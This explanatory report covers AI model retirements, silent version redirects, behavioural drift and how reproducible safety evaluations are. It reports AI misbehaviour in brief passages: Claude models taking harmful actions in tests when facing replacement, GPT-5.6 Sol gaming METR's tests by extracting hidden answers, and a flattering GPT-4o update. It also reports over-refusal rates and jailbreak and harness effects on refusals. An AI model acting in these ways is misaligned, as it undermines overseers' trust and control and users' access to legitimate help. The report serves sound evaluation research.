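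### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many subscribers objected, and within days the company restored the model for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 15 days later.

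OpenAI's main argument was that hardly anyone still used GPT-4o. It put the share at 0.1% of users each day. It also said that newer models had taken over most of the work and had improved in the ways GPT-4o's supporters wanted. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, 0.1% would be 800,000 people. Free users could not select GPT-4o, so the figure understates demand among those who could. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. A daily count also misses many people who used the model only once a week.

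Supporters campaigned to keep GPT-4o because they valued its warmth or had built routines around it. VentureBeat describes a critic who thought the campaign itself showed a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That argument has some force because OpenAI had to reverse a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. But people also protest when they lose a useful tool. A novelist who misses the model's style may write the same complaint as a lonely user who has come to depend on its praise, so the strength of a protest cannot show whether the model was good for its users.

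The protest kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for about six more months. This fits the theory that customers have influence when they can leave, since a subscriber can cancel in a minute. API customers kept GPT-4o for much longer. OpenAI removed the version tuned for ChatGPT from the API in February 2026 but left the dated snapshots running, and they are due to end 11 months after the model left ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also due to leave Anthropic's chat application first, in May 2026, six months before it left the API, according to Hong in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*. Subscribers therefore have less secure access to a particular model than business customers do, even when both pay.

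### One dated name, three models

In May 2025, Google kept a dated model name in service but changed which model it referred to, whereas retiring a model at least ends the use of its name.

Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 as a paid model on April 4, 2025. On May 6 it released an updated version, 05-06, and pointed the old name to it at the same price. Kilpatrick (2025) explained the redirect near the end of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a post about the new model's coding skills. He presented it as a convenience, saying customers needed to take "no action" to use the improved model, and mentioned that the new version made fewer errors when calling outside software.

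Customers who had chosen the dated name to avoid model updates disagreed. The developer H_Express started a thread titled *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* on Google's forum, arguing that a date in a name implies a fixed model. One contributor reported that internal tests now failed consistently, and another that a system for comparing legal texts had broken. A third spent hours looking for a fault in his own code before he found that a request for 03-25 had returned a reply with 05-06 in the version field. Techzine reported that a developer named Darcy, whose app for victims of violence had relied on settings that let it handle sensitive material, asked Google to restore those settings.

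These accounts come from people with a reason to complain, and they don't show that the new model was worse for most users. The change did not raise Google's revenue per token. But the replacement was worse at some things, and Google's next version, in June, aimed to fix problems that the May update had caused, according to *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*. One user in the forum thread found that the June version left out legal facts that the May version had included.

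How far Google broke a promise depends on what "preview" meant. Apidog's *All Model*, a copy of Google's guide from that spring, warned that a preview "may not be suitable for production use". It also used gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 as its example of how to specify a preview version. It said Google could swap an experimental model, a separate category, without prior notice, but gave no such warning for previews. By September, Google's *Gemini models* had added that previews "are not stable". A careful customer in April would have known not to build an essential service on a preview, but could still have reasonably expected the dated name to keep returning the same model or to fail.

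Under the definition used here, the change was silent for many of those it affected, despite the public blog post. Weeks later, a customer asked in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* why Google was discontinuing 05-06 before 03-25, which he thought he was still using. Google took eight days to reply to the main thread, and said only that it would take the feedback on dated names into account.

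Google redirected the name again by June 26, this time to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later set its shutdown for December 2. Based on those dates, the name was in service for 242 days and pointed to the model it described for 32 of them. The same thing happened in June to customers who had chosen to move to 05-06. One noticed that the style and accuracy of the answers had changed and asked about it in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, where a reply referred him to the changelog.

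Google still had the original model. It sells Gemini through two services, the Gemini API and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A contributor to the forum thread sent requests to both dated names on Vertex AI, using a fixed random seed and the lowest temperature, and got clearly different output. The output from the March name there matched that of an experimental copy of the March model. He did not publish sample sizes, but his result suggests that the same name led to different models on the two services.

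### What a pin fixes

A customer who pins a snapshot relies on the provider's promise to keep serving the same model under that name. In June 2023, Willison (2023) quoted Kilpatrick, then at OpenAI, as saying that models in the API were "static" and did not change without notice. Willison pointed out that this assurance did not mention ChatGPT. Most later promises are similarly limited, covering the weights behind a name in the API and often little else.

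| What can change | Pinned snapshot on a provider's machines | Weights on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed if the provider keeps its promise | Fixed |
| Numerical precision | The promise may not cover it | The customer decides |
| Routing and safeguards | The provider can change them | The customer decides |
| Instructions and tools in an application | The pin does not cover the provider's own applications | The customer decides |
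| Access | Ends when the provider retires the model | Lasts as long as the customer can run it |

The lower rows matter because users can get worse results while the weights stay the same, as happened with the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. Changes to the API can also affect a pinned model. On October 21, 2026, Anthropic introduced a version of its API that rejects any request that sets the temperature or either of two related controls on randomness. Suppose a laboratory has pinned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and always sets the temperature to zero so that its results vary as little as possible. If it moves to the new API version, it loses that setting, even though the weights are the same. Outsiders also can't use the new version to check the pin with the method that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used to detect changed models, because that method needs the lowest temperature.

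Retirement dates can also depend on where a customer buys the model. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google Cloud's services set their own dates for Claude models, so the same snapshot can be available through one service and gone from another. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether switching from gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 to plain gpt-5-mini would avoid the coming shutdown. It would not, because the short name is only an alias for the dated model.

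### Keeping weights and keeping access

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its model for writing code, that it would shut the model down three days later. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. Without access to the model, researchers could not have rerun those papers' experiments or tested new methods against it. After protests, OpenAI let researchers keep using Codex through a special programme. Today's six-month minimum gives researchers much more time than three days, but they still can't rerun experiments on a model after they lose access to it.

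In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and record any preferences the model expressed about future models. One reason was that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in safety tests when they faced replacement. Another was that Anthropic thinks it possible that models have interests of their own. Anthropic also acknowledges that when a model is retired, customers have to migrate and researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies.

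Keeping the weights does little for either group unless somebody runs them. Storing a model also costs far less than keeping it available. A 70-billion-weight model fits on an inexpensive disk, but the provider needs at least two processors to answer questions with it, even if only ten people use it. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights therefore allows it to bring back a retired model but doesn't commit it to doing so. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has not set a date.

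Claude Opus 3 is the exception so far. Anthropic retired it from general use in the API on January 5, 2026, then announced in February that paying users of its chat application could still select it and that API customers could apply for access. This access is more useful to a historian of AI or a devoted user than stored weights alone, but less useful to a company that needs a guarantee, because Anthropic provides it voluntarily and has not promised the same for later models. As a middle course, a researcher could reasonably ask the provider to load an old model for a few days each year so that others can repeat published tests.

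### Running the model yourself

The strongest version pin is a copy of the weights on a machine the customer controls. This is possible only when the weights are published, so it cannot protect customers who depend on Claude or GPT-6.

The cost of renting processors to run a model depends on how the customer uses it. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, the two needed for a 70-billion-parameter model cost $4,320 for a 30-day month, even when idle. If a hosting company charges $1 per million tokens for the same model, a law firm would have to process more than 4.3 billion tokens a month, or about 144,000 leases at 30,000 tokens each, before renting processors became cheaper. A laboratory repeating an old safety test needs the processors only while the test runs, so a ten-hour test would cost $60.

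The customer also takes over the provider's work of maintaining the software, installing security updates and deciding what to do when an update changes the answers. A copy of the weights isn't enough to repeat a result closely. A laboratory also needs to store the program that runs the model, its settings and the original prompts, and old software may not run on new processors.

Renting an open model from a host is cheaper than running it oneself, but the host may retire it. DigitalOcean gives customers 14 days' notice before it withdraws a model, after which requests fail. For Databricks, another host, Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy* sets a three-month notice period and lets customers keep the model running afterwards by paying for a dedicated service. Because the model is open, a customer can also take the same weights to another host. She would still have to check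 the new host's precision and settings, but would not have to adapt her prompts to a different model.

### Forced upgrades or scarce processors?

Several providers have given capacity as a reason for retiring or restricting models. Anthropic retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Google gave a similar reason when it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users, and Kilpatrick cited high demand when he paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. OpenAI was vaguer, saying in an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* that it was retiring a group of models in 2026 "to improve reliability and simplify model selection".

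This technical reason makes sense, even though a provider has an interest in giving one. A processor holding one model's weights cannot answer a request for another model until it loads that model's weights. If a model needs at least eight processors to run but its remaining customers need the capacity of only two, the other six are wasted. Retiring ten such models would free 80 processors, and serving their customers with another model might take only 20, provided that model needs no more computation per answer.

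The recommended replacements mostly don't fit the textbook pattern of forced upgrading, in which a provider pushes customers towards a more expensive product and refuses to keep the old one at any price. OpenAI suggests that GPT-4o customers move to GPT-6 Luna, which is far cheaper than GPT-6 Sol. Google sends Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to a model from its cheaper Flash line, and Gemini 4 Carbon costs the same per token as Argon. ChatGPT subscribers paid the same fee with or without GPT-4o. OpenAI also tells developers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model after its shutdown, which a company determined to drop old models would not offer.

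The timing of retirements is harder to interpret. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two days after it released Sonnet 5.5, judging by the new model's earliest retirement date. It announced the end of Opus 4 two days before the apparent release of Opus 4.7. This pattern would be expected whether Anthropic retires old models to free processors for new ones or to move customers to them. Anthropic also released models so often in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen close to a release.

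Retirement still steers customers towards the provider's newer models, even if its main purpose is to save computation. The provider profits from retiring a model only if enough customers stay, and redirecting their requests keeps them by default. When Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8, customers who did nothing stayed with Google, whereas an error might have prompted them to compare other companies' models. The redirects therefore help Google both save computation and move customers to its newer models. They also spare many customers an interruption, so they are not good evidence that Google planned to trap anyone.

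A shortage of processors explains the record of retirements better than a plan to sell more expensive models. If a provider retires a model because its processors are worth more elsewhere, a large customer can offer to pay for them to keep the model running, as OpenAI invites developers to do. A hospital that needs only a small fraction of those processors would also have to pay for the idle ones, or find other customers to share the cost.

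## Repeated measurements: drift and the reproducibility of safety evaluations

A hospital might pay to keep an old model running so that last year's safety tests still apply. If the model changes, someone has to repeat the tests. Researchers have been repeating tests on changed models since 2023, and an early comparison of two GPT-4 snapshots showed how much conclusions about whether earlier results still hold can depend on the choice of questions.

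### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that then ran ChatGPT. They sent both snapshots the same prompts through the API and kept the temperature low to limit random variation. In the result that attracted the most attention, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, and the figures seemed to prove it.

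Narayanan and Kapoor, who had objected to the retirement of Codex a few months earlier, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They gave the same snapshots 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March snapshot called almost all of them prime, while the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. The March snapshot typically listed the possible divisors but answered without trying them.

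Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 classified nearly every number as composite, which is enough to score about 50%. It also did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

The choice of composite numbers probably explains why the 84.0% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who thought all the snapshots were equally bad at the task. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a divisor below 30. More than half of the composite numbers in the range that Chen and colleagues used are even, and the March snapshot recognised even numbers. It could therefore classify the easy cases and guessed at the hard ones, whereas the June snapshot, given the same prompt, could no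 longer classify the easy ones.

The programming test caused a similar dispute. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems to a website that runs and checks code. The share that passed fell from 52% for the March snapshot to 10% for the June snapshot, mainly because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised an attempt to be helpful without checking whether the code was right. With the marks removed, the June snapshot passed 70% of the problems, while the March snapshot stayed at 52%. But the prompt had asked for code only, so a customer's software would have broken if it ran the answers directly.

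| GPT-4 on each task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tells primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that passes as written | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that passes without the formatting marks | 52% | 70% |
| Answers multi-step questions through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answers US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
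| Answers the same questions after a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Gives an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Chen and colleagues used a popular one that told the model to play an amoral chatbot.

Random variation can't explain differences this large. Chen and colleagues checked this on the opinion survey by running each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, but 27% differed between the March and June snapshots. Some measures changed less. *ChatLog* (2023) repeated questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly, and Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it recorded on common benchmarks as smaller than 5%.

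### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the tests showed a loss of capability. A model acquires most of its capabilities in pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is much cheaper and strongly affects which capabilities a given prompt elicits. A customer may be able to recover a lost result by rewording the prompt, but until she does, her product fails just as it would if the model had lost the capability.

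Safety evaluators need to distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour because the two call for different tests. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, an evaluator tries to draw out the most it can do, as a determined attacker would. To find out how often it gives harmful advice, the evaluator needs the settings ordinary users have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that August's updates, reports tests of capabilities at the highest reasoning effort and of safe behaviour at the lowest, which is closest to most ChatGPT use.

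A new version of a model that refuses more often may still have the same dangerous knowledge. One jailbreak worked on GPT-4 far less often in June 2023 than in March, but a different jailbreak might have worked on both versions.

### Refusals from one version to the next

Later studies have found that refusal rates can rise, fall or stay level between versions. *RAW* (2026) examined the riskiest tenth of prompts in logs of real conversations. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of these prompts, the November 2023 version 42% and the January 2024 version 26%. The prompts differed between versions, though their risk scores were similar, so differences between users may explain some of the change.

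*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) removed that problem by giving every model the same 141 requests about protein design. The requests come in groups of three, and each group sets the same task for three different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Each model answered each request five times.

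| Model | Refused, harmless | Refused, borderline | Refused, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as its predecessor. It could not refuse more of the dangerous requests, because earlier versions already refused all of them. The gap between the refusal rates for dangerous and harmless requests, which measures how well a model tells them apart, shrank from 66.7 to 23.4 percentage points.

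A stricter classifier, rather than a change in the weights, could have caused much of the jump in refusals. Judges gave safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models, and Weidener and colleagues think this suggests a few standard refusal messages. They attribute the effect to the whole access route, including any filters.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) found the opposite trend for an earlier pair of Claude models. They sent 726 hostile prompts to four models and later to those models' successors, and human raters judged the answers. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often, and more of the prompts drew out harmful content. Text prompts succeeded 4.3% of the time with GPT-4o and 26.2% of the time with GPT-5. The size of the change is uncertain, because the paper's summary gives a 4% fall for the same comparison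 and the number of raters dropped from 17 to 12 between rounds. The drop in refusals does not conflict with the results for Opus 4.7, since the studies covered different versions and subjects, but a general claim that Claude has become stricter or more lenient needs to specify the subject and version.

The best evidence for stability comes from open models. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour differs more between model families than within them. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the refusal rate on one set of prompts about social groups rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. The study concludes that one snapshot represents its family reasonably well. Opus 4.6 fits this conclusion, since it matched Opus 4.5 almost exactly, but Opus 4.7 does not.

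These models all had different names, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the same API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, twice, two months apart. In each conversation, a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs for 20 turns, and graders recorded how strongly the tested model encouraged the beliefs or pushed back. In the second test, the balance between harmful and protective behaviour had reversed. OpenAI broke no promise, because the name is an alias. But the first result no longer accurately described the model available under that name.

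Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with ChatGPT, which few evaluators test. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API, and it suggested outside help 40 times more often in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Each condition had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios may not be reliable. The findings are still a good reason not to assume that API test results apply to the chat application.

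Many answers can change even when average accuracy changes little. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on the medical questions fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of all answers may have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4.0% from wrong to right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found similar losses in updates that raised average accuracy, and no single measure reliably predicted which answers would get worse. A hospital therefore can't tell from a higher average whether the answers to the questions it cares about have become worse.

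### What a safety result refers to

An evaluation result is specific to a set of weights, a serving configuration, a test procedure and a date, and a statement such as "the model refused 98% of harmful requests" leaves out most of these. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, treats the model version, the form of the request and the serving date as "part of the measured system".

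The same model name can refer to different weights. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but left the July version in its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. The company also changes its questions and graders over time. If GPT-5.5 scores 94% in one card and 96% in the next, a reader can't conclude that the model improved.

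The serving configuration can matter more than the choice between two leading models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. The official harness, the software that connected the model to the games, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

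OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but later results support its explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves reasoning and uses compaction. The higher-scoring setup also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told The Decoder that such settings were fair if they were available to every API user and testers reported the settings and cost. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less even when each uses its own settings.

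The same problem could make a dangerous model look harmless. If an evaluator's harness discards the model's reasoning, as a bug in Claude Code did in spring 2026, the evaluator may report that the model cannot carry out a long cyberattack when it could in an ordinary product.

A harness can also change whether a model refuses. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models inside programs that help with chemistry and drug research, using an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request. GPT-5.5 refused 80% of the time on its own, but 6% and 8% of the time inside two of the chemistry programs, where the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 60%. Fewer refusals did not always mean more harm. Asked directly, GPT-6 Luna refused 46.0% of requests on its own and 8.7% inside a drug-research program, yet its rate of harmful answers fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

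Reasoning can hide a change in a model's weights from safety evaluations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to safety questions looked normal until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights behaved steadily worse as the share rose. Kaplan tested only one model and damaged it on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect. But providers and their customers reduce reasoning to save money, and a model that passed at the default setting might then fail.

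Safeguards also affect what an evaluator is testing. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to the final checkpoint (the finished weights) of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). METR's report does not define the term, but it suggests that OpenAI had removed some safeguards. Testing without safeguards gives a better picture of what an attacker could get by defeating them, but a worse picture of what most users can get. METR also saw the model's unedited reasoning. To repeat the work, an outside researcher would need OpenAI's permission to see that reasoning and use the railfree version.

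METR's result also depended heavily on how it scored cheating. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted those attempts as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Two evaluators with the same model and records could therefore publish results that differ more than twentyfold.

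### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a model refuses 80% of a set of harmful requests, and an evaluator wants to know whether an update has lowered this to 77%. With independent trials, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. Here

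n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940.

At one cent per trial, testing both versions costs about $59. Detecting a change in a rare event takes far more trials. If the rate of a harmful act rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the formula gives about 235,000 trials per version. That costs $2,350 per version at one cent per trial, but nearly $1.2 million if each trial is a long task that costs $5.

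Repeating a few questions many times is not a substitute for asking more questions. If a model always answers a given question the same way, 100 questions provide 100 independent results, even if the evaluator asks each one 30 times. Using the same questions for both versions helps because differences in difficulty cancel out. If 6% of answers change from a refusal to compliance and 3% change the other way, the evaluator can detect the three-point fall in the refusal rate with about 780 questions instead of 2,940.

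According to its system card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release by having it rewrite the last reply in past conversations with GPT-5.5. The company estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. Detecting a doubling of that rate under the standards above would require about 274,000 replies from each version. A provider with millions of users can collect that many fairly easily, but an outside evaluator usually can't.

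OpenAI's forecast also found a rise in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not adjust for testing several categories. Testing ten unchanged categories this way would produce one false alarm on average. The rise may be real, but confirming it would require a second test.

An evaluator who finds no change should state how large a change the test could have missed. If an evaluator runs 10,000 trials and sees no harmful act, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Kaplan recommends reporting such limits, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference between the samples should be close to zero, and its size roughly shows how noisy the test is.

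### What an evaluation should record

Someone who wants to repeat an evaluation needs more than a model name and a score.

| Part of the result | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact snapshot, the company serving it, and whether the test used the API or an application |
| Serving configuration | Reasoning effort, temperature, system prompt, tools, safeguards, and how the system treated earlier reasoning and long conversations |
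| Procedure | Every prompt, the number of attempts, the harness, and the rules for scoring refusals, partial answers and cheating |
| Date | First and last day of testing, with any service changes announced in between |
| Uncertainty | The null test, the margin of error and the smallest change the test could reliably detect |
| Evidence | The original answers, so that others can score them again |

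*RefusalBench* comes close to this standard. Weidener and colleagues fixed their prompts before testing any model, published the system prompt word for word, and stated the temperature, the number of trials and the route used to access each model. When they tried other system prompts on a smaller set of questions, refusal rates moved by no more than 6.7 points for the two Claude models. They moved by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three, so a report that left out the system prompt would be almost useless for those models.

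Evaluators often use another hosted model to grade answers. If the provider updates that model between two rounds, the tested model may appear to have drifted when only the scoring has changed. An evaluator who has kept the earlier answers can avoid this by having one grader score both sets together. Kaplan points out that a grader's consistent errors largely cancel when the same grader scores both versions.

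Providers often keep parts of the serving configuration private, so an outsider can't fill in every row. The date is a rough substitute for the missing entries, because it lets readers connect the result with a change that the provider discloses later.

### When a change calls for another test

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, particularly for a provider that updates its software daily. The amount of retesting should depend on which results the change could plausibly alter.

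| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| New weights or further training | Full retest |
| Lower numerical precision, less reasoning or a new system prompt | Partial: compare safety behaviour and key tasks with the old setting, and widen the test if anything moves |
| A new classifier or router | Partial: test harmful requests, harmless ones that resemble them, and every model that may answer |
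| Faster software that should preserve output probabilities | No safety retest if a technical check confirms that the probabilities match |
| New prices or menus | None |

Further training belongs in the first row even when its purpose is narrow. Kaplan cites research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it express harmful views on unrelated subjects.

OpenAI retested its August update to GPT-5.6, but not in full. It repeated its tests of prohibited content and most of its biology tests. It skipped one biology test in a group of three because the decision followed the majority and the other two results were already below the threshold. That reasoning is sound, since the third result could not have changed the decision. For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested near-final versions and said it had added no training meant to improve those skills afterwards. It skipped the tests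 of whether the model could speed up AI research because the August version had scored much like the July one on other measures. This is the weakest of the shortcuts, because two versions with similar general scores can still differ in one skill.

Providers can also be wrong about which changes are harmless. In August 2025, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made misrouting much worse. Running a small fixed set of questions after every change is an inexpensive safeguard. If a model normally passes 80% of 500 questions, this check would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 72.5%. Ordinary monitoring can't replace this check because a service can pass its standard health checks while its answers drift, as *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out.

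### The case against freezing models

A model that never changes keeps its known faults, so providers have a reason to update models even though changes cause trouble. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, the standard model in ChatGPT, in May and June 2026. The table gives the share of acceptable answers on prompts that the company chose because earlier models had handled them badly.

| Subject | At launch | May update | June update |
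|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

Freezing the launch version would have left OpenAI with a model that failed 17.1% of the hardest prompts about the sexualisation of minors, compared with 0.9% for the May version. These tests left out the filters that protect ordinary users, so the failure rates in ChatGPT should have been much lower. Freezing a model also helps attackers, because a jailbreak that works once can keep working for as long as the provider offers that version.

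Frequent updates repair some faults but also introduce others. In the June column, two of the four scores fell from almost perfect, although OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so chance may explain part of the fall. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users, did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm, with 90.1% acceptable answers compared with 96.7%. OpenAI released it anyway because it had seen no increase in bad responses during trials with real users.

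A provider can get some of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the weights fixed and updating the filters around them. Evaluators could then keep their results on the model's capabilities and repeat only the tests that the filters affect. Filters can block a dangerous recipe, but they are poorly suited to correcting a model that flatters its users or gives slightly wrong medical advice. Those faults usually need new training.

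When the weights do have to change, the provider could move ordinary users to the corrected version and keep the old one available to evaluators for a few months. The evaluators could then ask both versions the same questions to check whether the correction worked and look for new faults, without leaving the public on a model the provider knows to be flawed.

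## Rules and commitments: when must a changed model be disclosed or retested?

Four laws affect when a provider must report or reassess a changed model, though no law requires the provider to keep the old model running so that evaluators can compare the two. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with large-scale harm, such as help with building a biological weapon. A change that makes a model worse at summarizing leases for a law firm, but no more dangerous, will usually fall outside these three laws. The fourth, an older EU directive, protects consumers whose digital services change during a contract.

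### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A company that hosts another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if it modifies the model heavily. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Converting the weights to 4 bits takes far less, so these rules don't require a host to disclose it.

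Under the EU AI Act, developers must keep up-to-date documentation for each general-purpose model and give it to companies that build products on the model, and to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update therefore doesn't count as a new model, but the developer may have to revise the existing documents. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act's list of what developers must tell companies that build on their models includes the maximum input length but not reasoning effort, so a developer could halve the default effort without making any listed item false.

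The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such risk. These developers must keep assessing and reducing the risk of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Companies that sign the Code write a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation.

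The Code lists further training, access to new tools and more computation for answers as examples of changes that could do this, but it doesn't mention less computation. That makes sense for a rule about catastrophes, because a model that reasons less is usually worse at planning a cyberattack. But in Kaplan's experiment, the effects of harmful training appeared only with reasoning switched off, which suggests that less reasoning can also make a model behave worse. The Code could still cover such a case, since it also refers to material changes in a model's "propensities", or tendencies.

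If a deliberate change to a model triggers a report update, the company must finish a full risk assessment and revise the report before releasing the change. It must send the revised report to the AI Office within five business days of the report's confirmation, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 business days longer. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed. Every update needs a changelog with a version number and date. A customer trying to explain a failed test would find the changelog useful but may never see it, because the Code requires only a public summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

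The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, access models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

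Companies that build on a model can complain to the European Commission if they think its developer has broken the rules, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A hospital that built its own summarising tool could use this channel to report outdated documentation. The AI Office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That channel may be more useful for exposing silent changes, because employees can know about changes that customers haven't noticed.

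### California and New York

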